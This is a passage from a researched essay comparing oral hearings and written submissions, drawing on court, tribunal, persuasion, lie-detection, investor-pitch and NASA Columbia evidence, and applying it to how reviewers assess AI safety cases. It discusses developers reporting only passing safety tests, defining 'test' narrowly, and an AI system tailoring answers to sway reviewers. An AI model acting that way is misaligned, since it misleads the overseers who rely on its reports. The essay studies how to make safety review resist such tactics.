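Judges can also report how hearings affect them. Two judges on the Eighth Circuit, Myron Bright and Richard Arnold, recorded their views before and after argument for about ten months in 1982 and 1983. Other judges have offered estimates, which *The Case Against Oral Argument* (Duvall and Venter, 2017) collects.

| Judge | Court | Basis | Cases in which argument changed the judge's mind |
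|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Eighth Circuit | Records | 31% |
| Arnold | Eighth Circuit | Records | 17% |
| Rovner | Seventh Circuit | Estimate | 15 to 20% |
| Michel | Federal Circuit | Estimate | About 16% |
| Dubina | Eleventh Circuit | Estimate | At most 10% |
| Easterbrook | Seventh Circuit | Estimate | 5 to 10% |

Michel said that the briefs alone gave him a firm inclination in 80 percent of cases, and that oral argument failed to change it in 80 percent of those. By his account, argument reversed a firm inclination in 16 percent of all cases.

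The numbers agree fairly well, but they are self-reported. Bright, who reported the most changes, later published an article in defence of oral argument. A judge may also change sides because of a colleague's question rather than anything the lawyer said. Nobody checked whether the second opinion was better than the first, so the table counts a change as a success even if a lawyer's charm led the judge into error.

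Duvall, a former clerk to an appeals judge, uses such figures to argue for fewer and longer hearings. He reasons that if argument changes a judge's mind in at most 20 percent of cases, courts that hear argument in 30 percent of appeals are holding more hearings than they need. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the judges were mostly talking about cases they had heard, while the 30 percent is a share of all appeals. To cut only the hearings that won't matter, a court would have to know beforehand which ones will, and judges told the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers that they don't know this.

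### Questions and voices

Court watchers have long noticed that the lawyer who gets more questions usually loses. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, confirmed this pattern with regression analysis and found that the lawyer who gets longer questions is also more likely to lose. An earlier study that Venter describes reached the same result using about 340,000 questions from every Supreme Court argument from 1979 to 1995.

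This doesn't mean that questions make lawyers lose. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, offer two explanations. In the first, a judge who gets a poor answer asks again, so a weak case attracts a long string of questions. In the second, the judge has mostly decided and is using the lawyer to make a point to the other judges. Posner was an appeals judge himself, and the book gives an unflattering account of private deliberation, in which judges state their votes, rarely interrupt one another and avoid giving offence. At a hearing, a judge can imply that a lawyer's argument is ridiculous, which would be rude to say to a colleague who had just made it.

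Judges' questions at oral argument probably sometimes expose weak answers and sometimes serve as messages between judges. A panel of safety reviewers that cancelled its hearing would lose a test of the advocate. It could still get much of the benefit of the judges' exchanges by meeting without the advocate, provided its members were willing to argue with each other.

The most direct evidence about delivery comes from lawyers' voices. Supreme Court advocates traditionally open with the same sentence, "Mr. Chief Justice, and may it please the Court", so their voices can be compared on identical words. *Covering* (Chen, Halberstam and Yu, 2025) used recordings of this sentence from 1,901 arguments between 1998 and 2012. About 20 people recruited online, who knew nothing about the lawyer or the case, rated the voice in each clip of around three seconds for qualities such as confidence, intelligence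 and masculinity. Among men speaking for the party that had appealed, those with below-average masculinity ratings were 7 percentage points more likely to win.

This result is odd because, if justices were swayed by an impressive voice, confidence should matter or masculinity should help. Chen and colleagues think much of the explanation lies with whoever hires the lawyers. If law firms and clients like masculine voices, they will sometimes choose a man who sounds masculine over a man who argues better, and the man they choose will lose more often. An experiment they ran fits that account. If the account is right, the voice may never have influenced a justice, and moving the proceeding onto paper would leave the same weaker lawyers writing the briefs.

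Their one argument that the justices respond to the voice itself is that the pattern appears in the votes of Democratic justices but not Republican ones. If the voice were only a sign of a weak case, it should put off all the justices equally. This is suggestive, but softer-spoken lawyers might tend to represent the clients Democrats favour, and statistical controls may not catch all of that. A companion paper, Chen, Halberstam and colleagues' *Attorney Voice and the U.S. Supreme Court*, states that establishing causality is beyond its scope. It covers nearly 70 years of recordings, mostly with ratings that software inferred from the sound. Adding those ratings to the best existing forecasting model raised its accuracy on case outcomes from 63.4 to 64.5 percent but did not improve its accuracy on individual votes.

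None of these studies compares the same appeal with and without a hearing. That comparison requires an experiment, such as the one on tribunals described below.

### Whether to hold fewer hearings

In his 1986 article *The Value of Appellate Oral Argument*, Robert Martineau challenged the conventional view that appeals need oral argument. Corley and Feldman cite it for the observation that, as briefs became central, lawyers and judges thought hearings could add less. Some courts act on roughly this view. Venter reports that the Oklahoma Supreme Court decided more than a thousand cases over ten years and heard argument in twelve. Chief Justice William Rehnquist of the U.S. Supreme Court missed 44 arguments in 2004 while being treated for cancer, but wrote the Court's opinion in four of those cases. Courts can therefore work without hearings, although these examples are weak evidence of whether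 they decide as well.

Venter objects that a hearing can make judges worse at deciding cases. She analysed 100 arguments in the Seventh Circuit, classified the judges' questions as friendly, neutral or hostile, and used the number and tone of the questions to predict who would win. The predictions failed in about 10 percent of cases. She infers that judges arrive with a leaning and ask questions that confirm it, so the hearing hardens their opinion when it should test it.

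Venter's data fit that explanation and a more flattering one equally well. The judges may have read the briefs carefully, reached the right view and had no reason to change it. Venter had no record of what they thought beforehand. The predictions also failed 10 percent of the time, about as often as judges say argument changes their minds, so a supporter of oral argument could cite the same study.

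The American Academy of Appellate Lawyers has about 300 members, many of whom argue appeals for a living, so its support for hearings is unsurprising. It says hearings reassure the parties that judges have listened to them, let the public watch, and make judges do the reading. In some courts, one judge drafts a decision in an unargued case and circulates it to the others. The Academy worries that a busy colleague will sign without engaging with the case, and that the third judge, seeing two votes, would have even less reason to look closely. Reviewers of a 200-page safety case could easily sign off on a colleague's conclusion in the same way.

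The Academy's best argument is that hearings can correct mistakes judges don't know they are making. A judge can put a reading of the record or a statute to the lawyers, who can correct it if it is wrong. The judge can also ask about points the brief glossed over, and the lawyer has to answer on the spot. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg recalled few cases in which argument saved a side that was heading for total defeat, but several in which a likely winner lost ground because of what came out under questioning. This is one justice's recollection, but it counts against the idea that hearings mainly give advocates a chance to charm judges, since questioning can also expose weaknesses in their case.

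Venter would replace hearings with written questions to each side. Judges could still ask about what puzzles them, without being influenced by the lawyer's voice and manner. But the lawyer would have several days and a team of colleagues to prepare an evasive answer, and every follow-up would require another round of letters. Judges short of time might well stop after one round, which could leave a wrong answer uncorrected. Anthropic, for example, corrected its answer to METR about training pressure only after a follow-up question.

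## Whether hearings persuade or inform

British tribunals mostly settle disputes between individuals and the state. In *Understanding tribunal decision-making*, Thomas and Genn (2013) gave dozens of tribunal panels the same case and varied only how the panels received it.

In appeals over Disability Living Allowance, a benefit for people with disabilities, claimants won 46 percent of the time after a hearing and 18 percent of the time on the papers alone. Claimants could usually choose whether to have a hearing, so the difference may only mean that people with stronger cases asked for one.

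A similar figure from immigration law has already influenced policy. When the government proposed to limit the hearings at which claimants can renew an application that a judge has refused on paper, the Senior President of Tribunals pointed to research showing that claimants win 20 percent of them. The government dropped the plan, according to the University of Manchester's *Shaping Administrative Justice Policy-Making*. Some claims refused on paper do succeed at these hearings, but the 20 percent figure doesn't establish that oral argument is the reason. Claimants who renew also get a second decision, and those who expect to lose may not renew.

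### One appeal, 66 panels

Thomas and Genn chose a real appeal by the mother of a ten-year-old boy with ADHD, whose claim the government had rejected in full. They wanted a close case, and the members of the original tribunal had disagreed about this one. Sixty-six panels then decided it during a normal working day. Each panel consisted of a judge, a medical member and a member with expertise in disability.

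Some panels read only the original papers. Others read the same papers and watched a filmed reconstruction of the hearing. A third group saw no film, but their papers included a letter from the mother containing everything new that had come out at the hearing. The letter gave more detail about the boy's diagnosis, medication, behaviour at night and violence towards her and his siblings.

| | Original papers | Original papers and film | Papers with added information |
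|---|---|---|---|
| Panels that allowed the appeal | 24% | 60% | 50% |
| Members inclined to reject on first reading | 63% | 51% | 51% |
| Members who changed their view | 18% | 29% | 12% |
| Panels that would have adjourned | 88% | 44% | 86% |

The hearing raised the success rate by 36 points. Adding the information on paper raised it by 26 points, from 24 to 50 percent, and seeing and hearing the mother accounts for the other 10. If these figures are taken at face value, nearly three quarters of the hearing's effect came from what she said, which she could have put in a letter to the panel.

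There were too few panels to be sure of that division. The percentages imply that roughly 17 panels had the original papers, 14 had the fuller ones and 35 watched the film. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point gap between the fuller papers and the film runs from about minus 21 to plus 41, and that gap would have reversed if two of the 14 panels had decided the other way. The interval for the 26-point gap also includes zero, running from about minus 7 to plus 60. Only the interval for the total gap is entirely above zero, at 11 to 62 points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the hearing changed the outcome of this appeal, but much weaker evidence about why.

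Thomas and Genn's study also can't show which outcome was right. They picked a case on which competent people disagree, so the panels that rejected the appeal on the original papers may have been correct.

### What else the film changed

The clearest effect of the film was on adjournments. Panels could say they would rather postpone the case to get more evidence, and 86 percent of those with the fuller papers did so, compared with 44 percent of those who watched the film. That gap is too large to put down to chance, even with so few panels. Almost everyone who wanted to adjourn wanted official medical evidence of the boy's ADHD. All three versions lacked this evidence, but panels that had seen the mother were about half as likely to ask for it.

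The explanation may be innocent, since adjourning a real hearing makes the claimant come back, perhaps months later, and panels may have avoided it out of habit. But the same thing could easily happen in a safety review, where fewer people may keep asking for a missing test once the developer has explained in person why it is missing.

The film also made members more confident. On the two parts of the benefit, 44 and 52 percent of those who watched it were very or completely confident of their decision, compared with 24 and 23 percent of those who read the same information on paper. The paper group was no more confident overall than members given the original papers. The extra information seems to have changed what members decided without making them more confident, and the film itself had at most a modest effect on their decisions.

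Members were also most likely to believe the mother when they had seen her. Thomas and Genn note that she gave her evidence reasonably well, and ask whether members would have been as ready to believe someone who gave it badly.

The most puzzling result came before anyone had watched anything. After a first reading of identical papers, 51 percent of members who expected a hearing were inclined to reject the appeal, compared with 63 percent of the other members. Perhaps people hesitate to reject an appeal when they know they will hear more. The difference could also be due to chance or geography, since more of the film panels sat in London and Scottish members were more likely to reject at first. If expecting a hearing did cause the difference, it accounts for part of the 36-point gap, and neither information nor delivery explains that part.

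### The same message in different media

Psychologists have compared the same message in different media for decades, and no medium is the most persuasive overall, according to Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*. Live and video presentations draw attention to the speaker, which helps some speakers and hurts others. In a 1983 experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly, a likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in audio or in writing, and an unlikeable one was less persuasive on video. Putting an argument in writing therefore removes the disadvantage of being unlikeable as well as the advantage of being likeable, so an abrasive engineer with a sound safety case would do better in writing.

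Which medium persuades most also depends on how difficult the argument is. Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, gave people either an easy or a difficult version of the same argument. The easy version persuaded most on video and least in writing, while the difficult version persuaded most in writing. Chaiken and Eagly also found that people understood a difficult message best when they read it, presumably because readers can go back over what they missed. Chaiken had speakers deliver the message either confidently or hesitantly, and the confident speakers had no significant advantage.

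These results favour paper for safety cases, which are difficult texts. Paper made the difficult argument more persuasive, apparently by making it easier to follow, and a reviewer should want that kind of persuasion. Reading still doesn't guarantee good judgment. Chaiken (1980) found that readers with a stake in the topic were swayed by how many arguments a message contained and not by how likeable its author was. That is better than being swayed by likeability, but an advocate who knows it can exploit it by writing a longer document.

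These experiments are old and mostly small. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested 7,609 Americans on 48 political video advertisements and 24 popular videos about Covid-19. For each message, people watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or saw nothing.

Video made people more likely to believe that the events had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the Covid-19 clips, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 60th. Video had much less effect on whether people agreed with the message. That effect was 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, or about three or four percentiles.

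Wittenberg and colleagues call this advantage minimal, which is true in absolute terms. But the transcript itself moved attitudes by only 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, so video roughly doubled a very small effect. It is hard to say how this applies to professional reviewers, because people have usually made up their minds about the minimum wage, while a safety reviewer may have no opinion yet about a new model. The larger effect on belief fits the tribunal experiment, in which seeing the mother made her more believable. In both cases, people became more willing to accept that something had happened as described, and much of what a developer reports to a reviewer is also an account of what happened.

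### Watching for lies

People are bad at telling whether a speaker is lying, although the traditional defence of live testimony is that a judge can do so by watching the witness. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, so they leaned towards believing people.

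If a developer's staff make 100 statements to a reviewer and 10 are lies, a reviewer with average skill would catch about 5 of the lies but would also disbelieve 35 of the 90 true statements. Only about one in eight of the reviewer's suspicions would be correct. Requiring written submissions instead of a hearing would therefore lose very little ability to detect lies, and honest staff would not be disbelieved because they look nervous.

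However, in most of this research the judge can only watch. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports that the psychologist Tim Levine and his colleagues object to this because real interrogators ask strategic questions. In Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, an expert interviewed 33 people and judged all of them correctly. In a further study, five US federal agents could question people as they liked to find out whether they had cheated, and were right in 87 of 89 interviews, according to ScienceBlog.

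The researchers then showed recordings of the interviews to people with no expertise. These viewers were right 79.1 percent of the time in one study and 93.6 percent in the other, far above the usual 54 percent. Like the judges in the older research, they asked no questions themselves, but they did better because the interviewers had asked good ones.

*Active Deception Detection* reports that simply interacting with a speaker or asking questions works about as well as watching passively. Interviewers do better when they gather checkable facts, prompt the speaker strategically and encourage honest admissions. The near-perfect scores also come from a few skilled interviewers asking about one simple act, cheating. Whether someone cheated is a yes-or-no question that the person can answer truthfully by confessing. A developer often doesn't know whether its system is safe, so it may have nothing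 to confess.

This is a further reason not to rely on demeanour, which can at best reveal that speakers don't believe what they are saying. Nothing suggests that anyone was lying when Anthropic gave METR the answer about training pressure that it later corrected, so a reviewer watching them on a video call would have seen no sign that the answer was wrong.

### Pitches to investors

None of the evidence so far shows that delivery makes decisions worse rather than just different. Unlike a tribunal's verdict, an investment can be checked against later events.

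Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, collected more than 1,000 pitch videos, typically one to three minutes long, that startups had submitted to five American accelerators, programmes that invest modest fixed sums in young companies. They used software to score the founders' facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words, then combined the scores into one measure of how positive and passionate each pitch was. Pitches that scored one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to be funded. Because accelerators turned down the great majority of applicants, this was a 35 percent increase in the chance of funding.

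Among the companies that got funding, those with more positive pitches later hired fewer people and were less likely to raise further investment or survive. Hu and Ma think investors held passionate founders to a lower standard and so funded some weak companies.

Hu and Ma also ran an experiment with 102 students from a Yale course on entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten pitches, decided which companies to back, and estimated how likely each was to succeed. The students earned points for picking companies that did well and for accurate estimates. A pitch one standard deviation more positive raised their estimate of a company's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, from an average of 31 percent, although such companies were less likely to survive. Hu and Ma attribute 82 percent of the bias to mistaken beliefs of this kind and 18 percent to simply preferring enthusiastic people.

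The accelerator data can't establish that the investors were fooled. Hu and Ma do not claim that a passionate pitch harms a company, and their reading depends on assumptions about how quality varies among applicants. If most cheerful founders' companies are only just good enough to fund, while gloomy founders' companies are either hopeless or excellent, the cheerful founders' funded companies will do worse on average even if the investors apply the same standard to everyone. The experiment makes that explanation less likely, since the students' estimates were wrong in the predicted direction.

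Putting these pitches on paper would remove the faces and voices, but founders could still use positive and warm words, which Hu and Ma also counted towards the score.

### An advocate's speech and a reviewer's questions

The studies are easier to reconcile when grouped by who chose the subject. In advocate-led communication, such as a pitch, an opening statement or a slide presentation, the advocate decides what to cover and at what length. In reviewer-led questioning, the reviewer decides what the advocate must address. Either can be spoken or written. A safety case is advocate-led and written, METR's checklist was reviewer-led and written, and a court hearing mixes both in speech.

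The evidence that delivery sways people comes almost entirely from advocate-led speech, such as recorded pitches and political advertisements, where the audience could not ask questions. Most of the evidence that live contact helps involves questioning, including the interviews by Levine's experts and Justice Ginsburg's recollection of likely winners who lost ground when judges pressed them.

The tribunal experiment fits this division fairly well. British tribunals are inquisitorial, meaning the panel asks many of the questions itself, so most of the information that accounted for the 26 points probably came out in the answers. The panels in the experiment watched somebody else's hearing and couldn't ask anything. The uncertain 10 points therefore measure the effect of watching a witness, and leave out whatever a panel gains by asking about its own doubts.

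During the pandemic, the president of the immigration tribunal issued guidance on deciding appeals without hearings, and a charity challenged it in the English High Court. In Fordham (2020), *R (JCWI) v President of UTIAC*, the judge explained that a general norm of deciding these appeals on paper would be unlawful because it would conflict with basic requirements of procedural fairness. The charity had argued, among other things, that oral argument gives a party the "ability to respond to the points troubling the decision maker". A party can do that only if the decision maker reveals those points, which one-way written submissions do not require.

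A safety reviewer could act on this distinction by cancelling the developer's presentation and keeping the questions. But an answer can become another presentation. A reviewer who asks "Why are you confident that this is safe?" invites the developer to argue its case, and a skilled advocate can turn even a narrow question into a speech. The risk may be greater when an AI system is answering, since it can tailor every reply to the person who asked.

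The reviewer could also have one team question the developer and another team decide from a written record of the answers, without meeting anyone. The panels with the fuller papers were in roughly that position, and they allowed the appeal about as often as the panels that watched the film, as far as such small groups can show. But they read a tidy letter rather than a transcript full of interruptions and evasions, and they could not have anyone ask a follow-up question.

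Thomas and Genn attribute much of the gap between papers and hearings to the claim form, which did not draw out facts that a tribunal could get by asking. A better form might have included questions for the mother about her son's nights and medication from the start, but all its questions would still have been written before anyone read her answers.

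## Length limits, templates and mandatory fields

The claim form in Thomas and Genn's tribunal study drew out facts poorly, but forms can do this well. They can also restrict an advocate. A length cap limits how much the advocate writes, a prescribed order fixes where everything goes, and a mandatory field requires an answer to a particular question. Most official templates combine all three, but only mandatory fields do much to prevent selective disclosure.

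### Caps and prescribed order

US federal appeals courts once limited main briefs to 50 pages. Personal computers made that limit almost meaningless by letting lawyers adjust the spacing and formatting, so the courts began counting words. In December 2016 they cut the limit for a main brief from 14,000 words to 13,000, and for a reply from 7,000 to 6,500, according to a notice from the First Circuit (2016). Lawyers protested, and the law firm Butler Snow's article *Pithy Briefs to Become Procedural Mandate* (2016) quotes the president of the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers, who pointed out that some cases have complicated facts and law.

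A 7 percent cut to a length limit probably changes few decisions. A lawyer who is 1,000 words over will probably cut the points that help least, but the other side can raise them in its own brief. A safety case has no opposing brief, so a developer could leave out awkward results and blame the limit.

Caps do make padding harder, which helps if the sheer number of arguments sways reviewers, as it did some of Chaiken's readers.

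New drug applications are the best-known example of a prescribed order. Companies submit a common technical document, whose layout comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body that aligns drug regulators' requirements. ICH's *Organisation of The Common Technical Document* puts quality in module 3, nonclinical studies in module 4 and human studies in module 5, and separate guidelines fix the order within each. The parts of an American appeal brief must also appear under set headings "in the order indicated", according to the rule text published by the Seventh Circuit (2016).

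A reviewer who has read many files in the same format knows where to look, and an applicant can't hide a bad trial in an unexpected place. But the applicant can still leave the trial out or describe it in soothing terms under the correct heading.

### What a mandatory field adds

The common technical document also contains mandatory fields. Its clinical module includes a "Tabular listing of all clinical studies" (ICH, 2024), so companies may not leave any out. An older ICH text, *The Common Technical Document*, requires companies to identify the advice regulators gave them about their trials and discuss how they acted on it, which means a company that ignored the advice has to say so or leave an obvious gap.

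The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates new treatments for the health service in England. *Single technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies evaluation* (2015, last updated March 2026), its guide to the template for companies, asks for a table of the relevant trials. For each trial, the company must state whether its economic model uses it and, if not, why. The company must also assess whether the researchers measured more outcomes than they reported. The company's medical director signs a statement that it has disclosed all the trial data the evaluation needs, from anywhere in the world. If the company is slow or unwilling to provide any of this data, NICE can get it from the drug regulators.

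These fields prevent a company from omitting a trial simply by being brief. It has to disclose the trial, leave a field visibly blank or have a director sign a false statement. Glazer and Rubinstein's model supports the same conclusion, since specifying which pairs of results would count cut the reviewer's errors by more than half.

The template also reduces the damage that a length cap can do, because it limits how much the committee has to read without limiting what a specialist can check. The main submission may run to 150 pages, not counting appendices. The appendices go to an outside assessment group that critiques the submission, and the committee that makes the decision normally sees them only if it asks. A separate NICE template, for submissions based only on a cost comparison, caps the committee's summary at 25 pages and requires page references to the full evidence.

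### One pass in twenty tests

A mandatory field for all tests can matter because a developer could otherwise report only the tests its system passed. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10 percent chance of passing any one safety test, and its developer runs 20 independent tests. The system has about an 88 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9^20), and the developer could then report only that pass without saying anything false.

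Suppose also that a safe system passes each test 90 percent of the time, and that the reviewer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A reviewer who sees one pass and assumes it was the only test will become 90 percent confident that the system is safe. A reviewer who knows that the developer picked that pass from 20 results should be only 53 percent confident, since nearly every safe system and most unsafe ones would pass at least one of 20 tests.

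If the form has a field for every test run, the reviewer will typically see 2 passes and 18 failures, a record that a safe system would almost never produce.

Asking how many tests the developer ran is much better than asking for more passes. The table gives the chance that the developer of an unsafe system can show the required number of passes.

| Tests run | One pass required | Three passes required | Five passes required |
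|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 88% | 32% | 4% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

Five passes look convincing if the developer ran five tests, or even twenty, but mean almost nothing if it ran a hundred. A developer can sometimes run thousands of automated tests on an AI model at little cost.

Real tests are rarely independent. If a system fails for the same reason every time, running 20 tests gives the developer little more chance of a lucky pass than running one. What goes in the field also depends on what counts as a test. Developers run pilots, abandon runs when something breaks and change the instructions halfway through, so a developer could choose to describe 18 failures as debugging.

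A field for first answers would have shown that answers in Anthropic's staff survey had changed, which METR had to find out from another document. But no field for results can stop a developer from designing a lenient test. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example exploits this freedom to choose the test.

### Why silence should give bad news away

In theory, the reviewer may not need a mandatory field to get the information. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981: if an advocate can prove its claims, a sensible listener will treat silence as bad news, so the advocate will disclose nearly everything.

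Suppose every developer knows its system's safety score, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The developer can prove the score or say nothing, but it can't fake one. If the reviewer assumes that silent developers have the average score of 5.5, every developer with a 6 or more will prove its score. The silent developers then have scores between 1 and 5, so the reviewer should assume a 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 now do better by proving their scores, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 2. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with a score of 1 has nothing to gain by proving it.

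The argument can fail if disclosure would cause harm, for example if the details of a bioweapons test would help someone build a weapon. It can also fail if the reviewer can't verify the claim, or if developers disagree about whether a high or a low result is good news. A company might want investors to think its model is highly capable and regulators to think it isn't, so its silence about a capability test is hard to interpret.

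Another possibility is that the developer has no result to disclose. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and the reviewer can't tell which. Unraveling then stops early, because developers with a score of 5 or more disclose it, while those with 1 to 4 stay silent, like those who never tested. The reviewer's best estimate for a silent developer is about 4.6, so a developer with a 1 gains a lot by staying silent.

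When a mandatory field requires a developer to state whether it ran a test, the developer can no longer pass off a withheld result as one that doesn't exist. The reviewer can then assume the worst about any developer that ran the test but won't show the score.

The reviewer still has to draw that inference, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple laboratory version of this game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so they seem to have withheld bad news because they expected receivers not to be suspicious enough. Safety reviewers presumably get little such feedback, because they see few cases and a developer that withheld a result has no reason to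 reveal it later.

### Structured interviews

A template restricts the reviewer too, by making every advocate answer the same questions. The best evidence on whether this improves judgment comes from hiring. In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same planned questions and usually scores the answers on a set scale, while in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind.

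In a 2022 reanalysis of decades of hiring research, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found that structured interviews predicted job performance better on average than any other method they examined, including intelligence tests. The correlation with performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Assuming both interview ratings and performance follow a bell curve, the one of two random candidates who interviews better will be the better employee about 64 percent of the time with structured interviews and 56 percent with unstructured ones.

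The size of the advantage is uncertain. The estimates combine two earlier reviews. Before statistical corrections, one found correlations of 0.28 and 0.21, and the other found 0.36 and 0.13. Sackett and colleagues also stress that results vary a lot between workplaces. Structured interviews tend to have better questions, chosen for the job, so the fixed format may explain only part of the advantage.

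Free conversation can make a decision worse. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students to interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grades for a semester. The interviewers also received the student's earlier grades and were told that these were the best statistical predictor. Their predictions correlated at 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 when most of the same people predicted the grades of someone they had not met.

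Some of the interviewees secretly answered at random, choosing yes or no based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. Their interviewers did not notice, and were just as likely as the other interviewers to say that they had learned something useful.

This result is striking, but it rests on only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two semesters. A second study found that interviews made no detectable difference to accuracy. The first study found no benefit from limiting the form of the answers. Interviewers who could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions did no better than those who could ask anything.

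These interviewers wanted an impression of someone they already had good data on. METR, by contrast, asked Anthropic follow-up questions about a particular fact missing from the file, and got it. A safety reviewer could reasonably ask questions like METR's while avoiding a general chat with the developer's team, particularly when solid test results are already available.

### The Columbia slide

Formats can also hide important information. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Engineers assessed the damage using a computer model called Crater and presented their findings to NASA staff on PowerPoint slides. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

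One slide had a reassuring title that began "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". At the bottom, under several levels of bullet points, the engineers noted that the piece of foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. By that estimate, the foam was 640 times the size of anything used to calibrate the model. Later analysis put the ratio at 400. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, who suggested "Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

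The Board concluded that when engineers condense an analysis to fit a standard form or a slide, "information is inevitably lost". Time limits made the loss worse. The team cut its briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes, but it was only a three-minute item when it reached the managers running the mission. According to Tufte, a second panel that reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005 also concluded that technical reports were better than slides for engineering work.

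The slide was one problem among many, and a better document might not have changed the managers' minds. They had already turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the damage, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the person leading their meetings rushed towards the conclusion that the flight was safe.

The slide's format was also bad because it limited space and encouraged a hierarchy of bullets, but left the engineers to decide what went at the top. A form with a field for how far the case lay outside the model's test data would have put 640 on a line of its own.

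### Filling in the boxes

NASA also had forms like that, but they did not help much because people could fill them in with opinions. Hazard reports documented conditions that threatened the shuttle, and managers used them to justify flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that many of the reports relied on words like "believed", or on the observation that earlier flights had made the hazard an "Accepted Risk".

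The shuttle's list of critical items contained 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the spacecraft. NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for components that engineers couldn't redesign or replace. More than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without review. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, an expert committee had already complained that the written reasons for keeping such components seemed biased towards proving the design safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence to the contrary.

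Even NASA's factual records depended on how people classified events. Its problem database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them "in-flight anomalies", which hid how often foam was coming off. Similarly, a developer that gets to define "test" could define it so narrowly that a field for listing all tests is left empty.

Writers still have less room for advocacy in fields that require a fact, such as the number of tests run or the score on each, than in fields that require a reason. A company can always answer "Why is this risk acceptable?", and a good writer will make the answer sound convincing. Much of what the EU requires in its model report is of this second type, including the justification for accepting the remaining risk. Reviewers need these questions because a safety case needs an argument as well as numbers, but somebody has to check the answers. NICE has outside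 reviewers validate the company's ratings of its own trials, whereas more than 1,100 of NASA's waivers had gone a decade without being reviewed again.

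## Safety-argument notations GSN and CAE

A form can include a question about why a risk is acceptable, but the developer still decides how to structure the answer. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) constrain that structure by requiring the developer to break the answer into labelled pieces connected by arrows, so a reviewer can see which piece supports which.

### Where the notations came from

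Both notations draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people argue outside mathematics, where evidence can make a conclusion likely without proving it. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he separated a claim from the grounds for it and from the warrant, which is the reason the grounds support the claim. He also included a possible rebuttal, which states when the claim would fail.

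Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* reproduces an example about login credentials. The claim is that a company hands out credentials correctly, and the grounds are that staff collect them in person. The warrant is that the administrators who hand them over are honest and reliable. Most people would leave the warrant unstated, although the argument fails without it.

*Safety Cases*, a 2020 critical review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reports that Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard applied these ideas to safety cases in the 1990s. York's notation was GSN and Adelard's was CAE. Both are graphical, partly because software engineers had begun to use diagrams around that time. The method and review process in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) still come from Kelly's work.

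GSN has six main elements and a mark for unfinished work. The definitions below mostly follow Holloway's 2008 NASA paper, *Safety Case Notations*.

| Element | Shape | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that the argument must establish |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a goal breaks down into smaller goals |
| Solution | Circle | Evidence that the system meets a goal |
| Context | Rounded box | Definitions or background for another element |
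| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the author takes as true without argument |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a solution is good enough evidence for a goal |
| Undeveloped | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | The author has not supported this yet |

CAE has only claims, arguments and evidence. Its main practical difference from GSN is that the author has to write an argument linking a claim to its evidence. This argument serves roughly the same purpose as Toulmin's warrant. In GSN, an arrow can run straight from a goal to a solution, and a justification is optional.

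Both notations have rules about which elements can connect to which, but Graydon points out that these rules put almost no limits on the text inside the elements. Neither notation's basic form has a place for Toulmin's rebuttal, although GSN later gained an optional extension for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt part of a case.

### A sales pitch in GSN

Suppose a developer submits this paragraph about an invented AI model called Larch:

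> Larch is our safest model yet, from a company that has led the field in AI safety since the day it was founded. A world-class team of experts attacked Larch for six weeks and got no meaningful help with building a biological weapon. Larch also scored below human experts on our virology test. Its safeguards are robust. Our filter blocked 99 percent of harmful requests, and more than 200 engineers worked on safety at every stage. We tested Larch, and then we tested it again. We are proud of that work, and we are confident that Larch is safe to release.

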